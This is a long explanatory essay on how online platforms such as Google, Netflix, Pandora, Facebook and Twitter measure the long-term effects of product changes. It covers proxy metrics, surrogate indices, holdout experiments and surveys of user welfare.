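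*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants broadly agreed that comparisons between users are biased in this way, and those from media platforms doubted that anyone could remove the bias completely. In a 21-month advertising experiment, researchers at Pandora, a music-streaming service, had compared the true long-term effects with estimates from many methods that used ordinary user data, including some designed to correct for differences between users. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. Even so, two organisations at the workshop reported that a biased index usually led them to the same launch decisions as the long-term results.

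A company that has run many experiments can compare those instead. Each past test gives two numbers, the treatment effect on the proxy metric and the effect on the long-term outcome. If tests that raised the proxy also tended to raise the long-term outcome, that is some evidence that the proxy is a good guide. Free time can't explain the pattern in the same way, because random assignment gives both groups in each test about the same amount of it. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) shows that using averages for whole experiments also lets the surrogate index rely on weaker assumptions. However, a company needs at least as many past experiments as it has short-term measurements, and usually far more.

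The past tests also have to resemble the new one. One participant at the workshop described a team that finds a link between engagement after 7 days and engagement after 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every seventh day. The 7-day figure goes up, but it no longer predicts the 60-day figure as it did in the earlier tests. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate an AI model's answers, can fail in the same way when training makes the answers very different from the ones the reward model was fitted on.

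### How noise creates false agreement

Comparing experiments raises a statistical problem because random assignment makes the two groups equal only on average. In a small test, the treatment group may by chance contain more of the enthusiastic users, who will have more sessions and better retention whatever the company does. The test will then seem to show gains in both metrics, while a test whose treatment group has fewer of them will seem to show losses in both. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a company can see this by randomly shuffling the group labels in its old tests. None of the shuffled tests has a real effect, yet a chart of their results will still show the two metrics rising and falling together.

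Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, a study from Google, illustrate the size of the problem with 1,500 simulated tests. They set the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome at only 0.2. The noise in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation that an analyst would observe is the average of the two, weighted by variance:

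(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.53

A poor proxy therefore looks like a fairly good one. With ten times as many users in each test, the variance of the noise would fall from 2 to 0.2 and the observed correlation to about 0.28. More tests of the same small size would not help on their own, because each would add the same misleading pattern. The simulation is a little exaggerated, but many of Google's real proxies had noise correlations of about 0.6 with the long-term outcome.

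Larger tests are expensive, so companies also correct for the noise statistically. A company can estimate the noise from the variation between users within each test and subtract its contribution. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024), from Netflix, shows that with this kind of correction, many small tests are enough to recover the true relationship. A company can also split each test's users at random into two halves and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the long-term outcome in the other, so that chance variation in one half doesn't affect the measurement in the other.

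### Google's two ways of choosing a proxy

Tripuraneni and colleagues wanted a single measure of how useful a proxy would be in a new test. They define proxy quality as the correlation between the effect that the test will show on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, and both variances are of the proxy. The numerator raises a metric's score when it moves in the same direction as the long-term outcome, and the denominator lowers the score when the metric is insensitive.

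The formula implies that the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose metric A has r = 0.8, but in an ordinary test its noise variance is 8 times the variance of its true effects. Its quality is 0.8 / √9, or 0.27. Metric B has r = 0.4 and a noise-to-effect variance ratio of 0.5, so its quality is 0.4 / √1.5, or 0.33, and the team should use B. In a test with 16 times as many users, the ratio falls to 0.5 for A and 0.03 for B. A's quality rises to 0.65 and B's to 0.39, so the team should switch to A.

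The researchers applied this method to 307 past tests of a recommendation system. They combined three proxies that in-house experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction, choosing the weights that maximised quality for a test of the given size. An older method chose fixed weights that maximised the "proxy score", which resembles Bing's agreement formula with equal weights but compares the proxy with the long-term outcome instead of a panel's verdicts. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose the weights for both methods on one part of the collection and measured performance on the rest.

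| Metric | Share of tests with a significant result | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Older combination | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Proxy 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Proxy 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Proxy 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new combination was only slightly better than the older one, and its quality of 0.30 is low in absolute terms. If true effects and noise are normally distributed around zero, as Tripuraneni and colleagues assume, the chance that the proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(0.302)/π, or about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This figure includes many tests with tiny effects, and results strong enough to act on should be more reliable. Still, it suggests that a small movement in even a carefully built proxy is weak evidence about the long-term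 effect.

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) treated direction and sensitivity as separate goals. The long-term outcome was daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test. Across 70 candidate metrics and more than 300 tests at Google, more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with that outcome. Early daily active users had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

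The team looked for weighted combinations of metrics that were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination improved sensitivity or correlation without worsening the other. To find them, they divided sensitivity into 14 ranges and searched each range for the combination with the highest correlation. They then chose one proxy from the resulting short list on statistical and product grounds.

Google then used the chosen proxy in more than 500 further tests over six months. It gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as early daily active users did. In tests where the long-term outcome changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for early daily active users. It never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome in these tests, and it did so in fewer than 1% of cases in the team's other analyses.

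These are strong results for a metric that has to predict daily active users a few weeks ahead. They don't show what happens after the thirtieth day, when a feature like the annoying notifications might do most of its damage. Zito and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations they used to choose the proxy also included the shared noise, although the later tests are a fair check on the proxy they chose. Daily active users, like Bing's sessions per user, measure use and not welfare, so even a proxy that predicted them perfectly could miss harm to users.

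### Netflix's 200 tests

Netflix examined whether two weeks of data would have led it to the same decisions as two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 past tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms in total. It used a very simple index that predicted a user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same outcome on each of the first 14 days.

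The index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because most changes had no detectable effect. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It reports that 86.5% of the index results were not significant, and that 7.5-point difference means the two methods could have agreed in at most 92.5% of cases.

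The results for launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect at 63 days, and none had a significant harmful effect. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes with a significant positive effect at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that speed makes up for the missed improvements. A company that finds 65% of the improvements needs about 54% more tests to find as many (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), while cutting tests from two months to two weeks could make room for up to four times as many tests.

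The argument assumes that extra tests require few resources and that the company has enough good ideas to fill them. The comparison also favours the index somewhat, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and any luck in those days affects both figures. Two months is also a short time over which to measure long-term results for a subscription service.

Netflix later judged candidate proxies by the decisions they would have produced. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to estimate how much the long-term metric would have gained in total if the company had launched changes according to each proxy. A new combination of metrics did better than the existing one. Netflix adopted it and had used it in 257 tests by the time of the paper. This method estimates whether following a proxy would have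 improved the long-term metric without explaining why the proxy works, which is reasonable as long as future tests are like past ones.

### How often the long-term effect reverses

The experts at the 2026 workshop agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign, and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make interesting papers. Many found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the long-term metric itself. They also distrusted complicated indices, since a team that can't explain why an index moved will soon stop believing it.

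They said reversals are more common with changes to how much a ranking favours high-quality or relevant content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some price tests. Facebook has seen roughly the opposite of the notification example. When it began sending people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the control group. A company relying on the early figures would have dropped the change.

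These exceptions matter more than their number suggests, because quality, relevance and notifications are where a company chooses between more use now and a service people will want to keep. The evidence that reversals are rare also comes from an unrepresentative set of tests. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop a test early when the effect is very large in either direction, and keep long experiments for their most important launches. Companies have therefore seldom measured the long-term effect of a change that looked bad in its first week, so they have had few chances to find out that such a change was good.

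The participants concluded that a company must run some long experiments to validate a surrogate index, and that even a few are very valuable. Zito and colleagues give similar advice from their experience at Google. They refit their proxy every five or six months, and the best check they have found is a holdout group that receives none of the changes launched based on the proxy.

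## Measuring long-term effects with holdout experiments

### One change or all of them

A holdout from a single change measures only that change's long-term effect, such as whether a new notification setting still brings people back a year later. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more, although most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

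A global holdout is a group of users who get none of the launches in a given period. Comparing them with other users measures the launches' combined effect, which can be much smaller than the individual tests suggest. Fifty launches that each measured +0.2% should add up to about +10%. If the holdout shows +4%, some of the measured gains may have been luck, some may have faded, and some features may have competed for the same minutes of users' time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms use holdouts to set targets. A team's goal for the next 6 to 12 months is the difference in a metric between users who have its new features and a group that doesn't, so the team gets little credit for a gain that disappears after launch.

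Bing has kept 10% of its users in a holdout group, which is a lot of people to leave out. The reason for a large group is precision. With h users in the holdout and r users outside it, the smallest difference that a company has an 80% chance of detecting is about

δ ≈ 2.8σ × √(1/h + 1/r)

A company with 100 million users and a metric whose standard deviation is three times its average can detect a difference of about 0.84% with a 1% holdout, and about 0.28% with a 10% holdout. But if the withheld launches would have raised revenue by 2%, the smaller holdout costs the company 0.02% of its revenue and the larger one 0.2%.

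The company also has to decide how long to run the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues report that, according to experts at the 2026 workshop, a change to a social media platform's ranking takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test would measure less than a third of it, and a three-month test almost 90%.

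Some effects take even longer to measure because they change sign. Facebook removed some of the terms in its ranking formula that push down low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower than in the holdout group after three weeks, but higher within three months. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected both cases, don't give the size of either later effect.

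### How Google isolated what users learn

Over time, Google users may learn to skip the ads alongside their search results or to give them more attention. Google's engineers call these habits ads blindness and ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains how the company's search ads group measured them.

Simply running an A/B test for several months doesn't measure slow changes in users' habits well. If the treatment group sees more ads, it will click on more ads for that reason alone, and this immediate effect varies with the season and with every system update. The variation can easily be larger than the change in habits. The engineers tried to correct for it with statistical models and found this basically impossible.

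Google's solution was to add a "post-period". After months of showing the two groups different pages, Google shows both the same page and compares them again. Engineers normally run this kind of comparison to look for faults in the experiment system, since any difference between the groups is a sign that something is wrong. After a long exposure, however, the difference is the effect Google wants to measure. Both groups now see the same ads, so if one group clicks less, it must be because of what its members experienced earlier. Google also compares the groups on identical pages before the treatment starts, to check that they began alike.

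A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended. Google therefore added another group. Each day, in effect, it picks a new random set of cookies (the small files by which a website recognises a browser) and shows those users the treatment page for one day. They see the ordinary page on almost every other day, so their habits are those of ordinary users. Each day, the engineers can compare them with people who have seen the treatment page for months, to measure how much those people have learned so far.

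Suppose showing more ads immediately raises revenue by 5%, but after several months people have learned to click 8% less. If advertisers pay the same for each click, the groups compare as follows.

| Group | Revenue relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Extra ads for one day only | 1.05 |
| Extra ads for months | 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 |
| Extra ads for months, then the ordinary page | 0.92 |

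The long-term result is a loss of 3.4%. The engineers can measure the learned effect directly in the post-period, which gives 0.92, or calculate it while the treatment is still running by dividing 0.966 by 1.05.

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the learning for 10 changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all 10 fairly well. In the example, the learned change in clicks after t weeks would be

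L(t) = −8% × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ sets the speed. If τ is six weeks, a two-week test shows an average gain of 3.7%. Revenue drops below its original level in the sixth week, but it takes about 13 weeks for the later losses to cancel out the early gains. A manager who looked only at total revenue for the quarter would see almost no change from a decision that loses 3.4% a year from then on.

### Ad quality and the cut on mobile phones

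The conference paper on this work, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), concludes that people's habits depend on the quality of the ads they have already seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ad was and how good the page it linked to was. A blog post about the paper, also called *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), explains why the number of ads matters too. To show more ads, a search engine has to include lower-ranked ones, so the average ad gets worse and people learn to look at ads less.

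The team built a model that predicts the learned effect from measures of ad quality taken during a short test. It has the same purpose as a surrogate index, but the team fitted it to the results of long experiments instead of comparing users. They had very little data, because each data point was a separate study with about three months of treatment. Several studies also tested similar changes, and the team had to account for this because a model fitted to one study and checked on a near-copy will look more accurate than it is. They also preferred simple, interpretable models. The model predicted people's responses to a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to model.

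Google used the results to include the long-term effect in a new overall evaluation criterion (OEC) for ads. In 2011 it changed the formula that decides which ads appear and in what order, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. The learned effects were especially strong on smartphones, and over two years Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

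The researchers worked in Google's ads group and give no revenue figures for the cut, so outsiders can't tell how much the company gained. Still, Google's decision to halve the ads is good evidence that it believed the measurements, since the change would have appeared to lose money in any short test. The decision worked out well for users because they could easily respond to bad ads by ignoring them, and Google earns money from search ads only when people click.

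### Pandora's 21 months of extra ads

Listeners can't skim past an audio ad in the same way. From June 2014 to April 2016, the music-streaming service Pandora tested how they respond to more ads. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed data on almost 35 million listeners in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. Pandora interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads each time. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% stayed on the usual schedule of four breaks an hour, with an average of 1.5 ads per break.

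The difference in the number of ads between the groups was smaller than planned because Pandora couldn't find an advertiser for every slot and the experiment covered only its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The group with the most ads heard 5.0 an hour, the control group heard 3.6, and the group with the fewest heard 2.7.

In the last month of the experiment, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, while the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. Across all groups, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%, with a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 2.3%. The total number of ads mattered much more than how Pandora arranged them, though listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks.

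At first, a 10% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2%. The reduction had grown to 0.7% by the end of the experiment, and it levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three. About 40% of the lost hours came from people who had stopped listening altogether by the final month, and another 42% came from people who listened on fewer days. Shorter sessions accounted for much less of the loss. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, which changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

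Goli and colleagues also show how much Pandora would have overestimated the effect of ads on listening if it had relied on its ordinary user data. When they compared listeners within the control group, each extra ad per hour appeared to reduce listening by 3.5%. After they adjusted for age, postcode and past behaviour, the figure rose to 6.3%, three times the true effect. The main reason is probably that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen all day use up the ads available for them and so hear fewer per hour, which makes it look as if fewer ads lead to more listening.

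The long experiment's results suggest that extra ads increased Pandora's revenue. The researchers had agreed with management to present their scientific results without discussing company policy, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The group with the most ads heard 38% more ads per hour and listened for 2.9% less time, so Pandora played it about 34% more ads (1.38 × 0.971 ≈ 1.34). Unless advertisers paid much less for each ad, ad revenue would have gone up. The extra ads also persuaded more people to buy an ad-free subscription for $4.99 a month. Measuring the long-term effect gave Google a financial reason to show fewer ads, whereas at Pandora it showed that listeners disliked the ads more than a short test would suggest, but not enough to make them unprofitable.

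### Facebook with fewer notifications and with no ads

The kind of learning that Google measured may also explain the result of Facebook's notification test, in which people who got only the more relevant alerts used the site less at first but more after a year. Someone who gets ten pointless alerts a day learns to ignore them all, and may start opening them again once most are worth reading. The test still measured time spent on Facebook, which is useful to the company but weak evidence of whether people were better off.

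In another long experiment, Facebook has shown no ads in the news feed to a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. It assigns people to this group when they join Facebook and never moves them, so they have never seen an ad in their feed. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis et al., 2025) used the group to estimate how much ads reduce the value of Facebook to its users.

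In the spring of 2022 they surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries. They offered each person a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. The offer was real for some of those who accepted, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Saying yes to $20 when a month of Facebook was worth $40 to them could have left them worse off. The researchers then modelled how the chance of refusing depended on the size of the offer:

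log-odds of refusing = β₀ + β₁ × ln(offer)

The typical value of Facebook is the offer that half of people would refuse. The log-odds of refusing that offer are zero, so the offer is e^(−β₀/β₁).

This came to $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with ads. The 91-cent difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from $1.25 higher in the group with ads to $3.06 higher in the group without them (the paper prints these limits with the signs reversed). Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that either people don't mind the ads much or the ads' benefits, such as helping people discover products, make up for the annoyance.

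That seems right for large effects, but the interval doesn't rule out that ads could reduce Facebook's value to a typical user by about 10%. The interval is also wide compared with ad revenue. Facebook's average revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month worldwide, but $5.12 in Europe and about $16 in the United States and Canada, where many of the people surveyed lived.

People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, which is substantial harm if judged by time spent, but the survey detected no loss of value. Both results could hold if, for example, ads mostly send people to other websites or replace posts that would have kept them scrolling without benefiting them much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

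Four of its seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth did so during the research. The survey also reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone whom the ads had driven away. The researchers checked for this and found little sign of it. People in the group with ads had typically been on Facebook only 11 days longer, out of more than 11 years. A deeper limitation is that the experiment removed ads for one person in 200, so it can't show what Facebook would be like if nobody saw ads. The company would then need another source of income and might run the service quite differently.

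### What goes wrong in long experiments

Facebook could keep people in the same group for nine years because its users log in. Many websites recognise visitors only by cookies, which people delete or lose when they change devices. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft paper, lists unstable cookies among the main hazards of long tests. Someone who clears their cookies looks like a new visitor and may be assigned to the other group. Suppose extra ads reduce clicks by 8% among people who have seen them for months, but a quarter of the cookies in the treatment group belong to people who saw the ordinary page until recently and whose clicks have not yet fallen. The measured reduction is then only 6% (0.75 × 8).

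An analyst can avoid this by counting only cookies that lasted the whole test, but people who never clear their cookies may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues faced the objection that their results might reflect some peculiarity of long-lived cookies. They answered that ad quality reliably predicted the learned effects, and that there is no obvious reason why it would predict a fault in the cookies. This is a good argument that the learning was real, though lost cookies could still have made it look smaller than it was.

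A similar error occurs when people leave the service. Suppose a group contains 80 people who visit 10 times a week and 20 who visit 5 times, for an average of 9 visits. If a change annoys the 20 into quitting, the average among those who remain rises to 10, even though total weekly visits fall from 900 to 800. Analysts can avoid this error by dividing by everyone originally in the group and counting those who left as zero. Goli and colleagues did this for total listening at Pandora, where only 14 million of the 34 million listeners in the analysis were still active in the final month. They couldn't do it for hours per active day, and they warn that this measure may understate the effect because the listeners who minded the ads most probably left first.

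A holdout can also misrepresent the old product, because its members share a service with everyone else. From 2016 Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. But the people who wrote those posts were mostly writing for an audience that saw the ranked feed. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, such experiments measure the effect on readers and miss any effect on writers. If Twitter had gone back to chronological order for everyone, people might have posted different things. Separating the groups more strictly can create new problems. If a company trains one recommendation system on the treatment group's clicks and another on the control group's, the experiment tests something slightly different from the system users eventually get, which learns from everyone.

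Products also change while a test is running. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies often keep improving a big redesign during a long experiment, so the final figure covers a series of versions, some of which no longer exist. A system that learns from its users' clicks will change even if no engineer touches it. Google's post-period solves part of this problem by comparing the groups on the same page at the same time, but it measures only what people learned from everything they saw before, so it can't separate the effect of the version they saw in March from the effect of the one they saw in May.

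Charts of long experiments can also mislead. Dmitriev and colleagues warn about "perceived trends", which are patterns over time that don't reflect a real change in the effect. These can appear when a chart shows the average of all the data so far. If the first week is unlucky, the line starts low and climbs as more data come in, which looks as if users are slowly warming to the change. Plotting each week separately avoids this but makes the chart noisier.

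Withholding improvements causes practical difficulties besides lost revenue. Engineers have to keep the old version working alongside the new one, and each later feature has to work with both. Users in the holdout go without changes the company believes are good for them, which is hard to justify if one of the changes fixes a safety problem. These difficulties help explain why there is so little systematic evidence about how the effects of ordinary changes develop over time.

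### When users have nowhere else to go

Even a holdout without any of these faults measures only the choices people make among the options they have. Suppose a search engine is worth 10 to someone and the best alternative is worth 3. If the company lets quality decline until its service is worth 8, the person has no reason to leave. A ten-year holdout would show no effect on retention, because people in both groups still prefer the service to the alternative. If the alternative were worth 9, the same decline would make the person switch.

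In a 2020 experiment, Google degraded its search ranking for about three months and lost less than 1% of its search revenue. Google had few serious rivals at the time, which matters for interpreting this result. The federal court that ruled against it in the 2024 antitrust case put its share of American searches at nearly 90%.

Three months may have been too short to see the full loss. Sigerson and colleagues note that at Pandora, the effect of extra ads after a year could be more than double the effect after two months. If Google's loss had also doubled, it would have been between 1.3% and 2% of revenue. That is a lot of money for Google, but still a small response to such a noticeable decline in quality.

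Users may have responded so little because they did not care much about the worse results, or because they cared but had nowhere better to go. The court's conclusion that Google could degrade search without losing significant revenue holds in either case, but the harm to users is much greater in the second. Revenue and retention cannot distinguish these explanations, and a longer experiment would not help if the alternatives stayed as poor. Asking people how much money they would accept to give up the service, as the Facebook researchers did, could in principle reveal the difference. In the example, the service's advantage over the best alternative falls from 7 to 5, so the person would give it up for less money, even though they still use it every day.

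## Measuring user welfare with surveys and deactivation studies

Even when people have good alternatives, their behaviour can be a poor guide to what is good for them, because they don't always do what they would choose on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad wouldn't cause this problem, but a host who only watches how fast the bowls empty can't tell the difference, and neither can a platform that only watches engagement. Researchers have therefore tried to measure user welfare more directly, mostly by asking people about it or by paying them to stop using a service and seeing whether they feel better.

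### Why more use can mean less value

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and whether to stay whenever an item fails to hook the impulsive self. Only the reflective self's benefit counts as the user's welfare. The model has four quantities:

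- v is the average value of an item that the reflective self still wants.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call moreishness.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there and gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the user has had enough but stays as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases together gives

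items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its videos more moreish without improving them.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As a platform makes its service more moreish, visits get longer and each change looks like progress in an A/B test, until the user decides on reflection that the service is no longer worth it and abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

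Session length can't show whether this is happening, because a platform could also get people to watch nine items by finding videos that hold the reflective self's interest for that long. That visit would be worth 18 instead of 6, but the logs would look the same. Counting visits, as Bing does with sessions per user, is better in principle because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But in the table, the value of a visit falls by 90% before this user stops coming. In a large population, some people would leave earlier, so retention would give some warning, though perhaps late.

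Engagement can also mislead when the content isn't moreish. If a repair takes nine short videos to explain and each is worth 1.5 to the viewer, the viewer gains 4.5 after subtracting 1 per video for their time. Five videos worth 3 each would give the viewer 10, though engagement would be lower.

The model also identifies conditions under which a platform can safely maximise engagement: no content is very moreish, and all of it is about equally valuable per item. If p never exceeds α, and v always stays within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

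2β × (items viewed at the user's best setting) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and five items, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a possible value of about 10. If α is 0.5, the limit rises to 4.1. A train timetable site may well meet these conditions, but an endless feed of short videos probably doesn't.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in the table comes entirely from the platform misreading users' behaviour. They also simplify by giving no weight to impulsive enjoyment and by assuming that a user's reflective self correctly predicts how a typical visit will turn out. A user who underestimates how long they will stay might keep visiting even when the true value of visiting is negative.

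### Turning survey answers into a ranking

YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. According to its published account of its recommendations, it counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five. Nobody rates every video, so the company trained a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have answered. Facebook described a similar approach for its news feed in 2019. It asked samples of people whether posts had been worth their time and used the answers to predict which other posts people would find worthwhile.

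A simple way to use such predictions is to multiply the expected watch time by the predicted chance of a high rating. If a viewer is expected to watch video A for 20 minutes and has a 30% chance of rating it highly, A scores 6. Video B, with 12 minutes and a 70% chance, scores 8.4 and ranks above A, although A would rank first on watch time alone. Real systems combine many more signals.

The quality of the predictions is limited by the survey answers used to train the model, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than logs. Where answers are missing, the model has to rely on other data about each viewer and video, which is largely logged behaviour. If people usually like the videos they finish, the model may predict high ratings for anything people finish, including the videos they regret, and the ranking would again favour engagement.

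The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all viewers are satisfied, and 2% of satisfied viewers answer the survey, compared with 1% of dissatisfied viewers. Two-thirds of the answers will then be positive. A larger survey with the same response rates would give the same wrong figure more precisely. The survey will also miss people who have already left the service.

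Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Someone can honestly give a video five stars for entertainment and one star for being a good use of the evening. A company has to choose which question represents its goal, much as it has to choose the weights in an overall evaluation criterion.

Optimisation then makes the prediction errors worse, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. For example, a model might rank 1,000 videos that each have a 50% chance of pleasing a certain viewer, using predictions that are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed, the top-ranked video will have a predicted chance of about 82%, but its actual chance will still be 50%.

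YouTube holds back some survey answers from training and uses them to test the model's predictions. This is a sensible check on average accuracy, but the answers come only from people who respond to surveys, about videos the current ranking has shown them, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts for people who never respond or for videos a new ranking would promote. A company can address the second problem by running an A/B test of the new ranking, surveying both groups and comparing their actual answers.

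Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is safe to optimise. If past changes that raised engagement also tended to raise satisfaction, a company can rely on its much larger stock of behavioural data. They also suggest checking whether people rate long visits higher or lower than short ones, but this test can miss a lot of harm. In the example above, their results imply that people would still rate longer visits higher at p = 0.8, when impulsive viewing has already destroyed 4 of the 10 points of value.

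A company could also ask people how much time they want to spend on its product and compare the answer with how much they actually spend. The gap measures how much the product draws people into using it more than they want to, but it would make a bad target because it is also zero for people who never visit.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including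 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations of the chronological feed. The difference for angry tweets was 0.47, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 68th percentile.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
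| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Internal experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the service with this ranking than with the chronological feed, but the study's participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall and liked its political tweets less. The choice of question also matters a great deal, because a survey that asked only whether tweets made people happy would have favoured the engagement ranking, while one that asked only about anger would have favoured the chronological feed.

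Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that that person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness, largely because it left out tweets from the other political side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own party and about as many on the other one, and their opinion of the other side was not significantly better than with the engagement feed.

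That drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets had tied scores, since people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Reducing hostility is a goal the users hadn't stated, so someone at the company would have to decide it was worth pursuing.

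The researchers built the third feed from answers people had already given, so it was bound to score well on those answers. They did not have anyone use it for a week and report back. A real platform would have to predict people's answers for most tweets, and would make errors, though it could also choose from far more than twenty.

The audit covered only one service at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. It measured reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may not last. Milli and colleagues note that a separate experiment with the rankings on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on hostility between political groups after up to three months.

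### How much use people would rather avoid

In 2020 the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure the gap between how much people use social media and how much they would choose to use it. For their paper *Digital Addiction* (2021), they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

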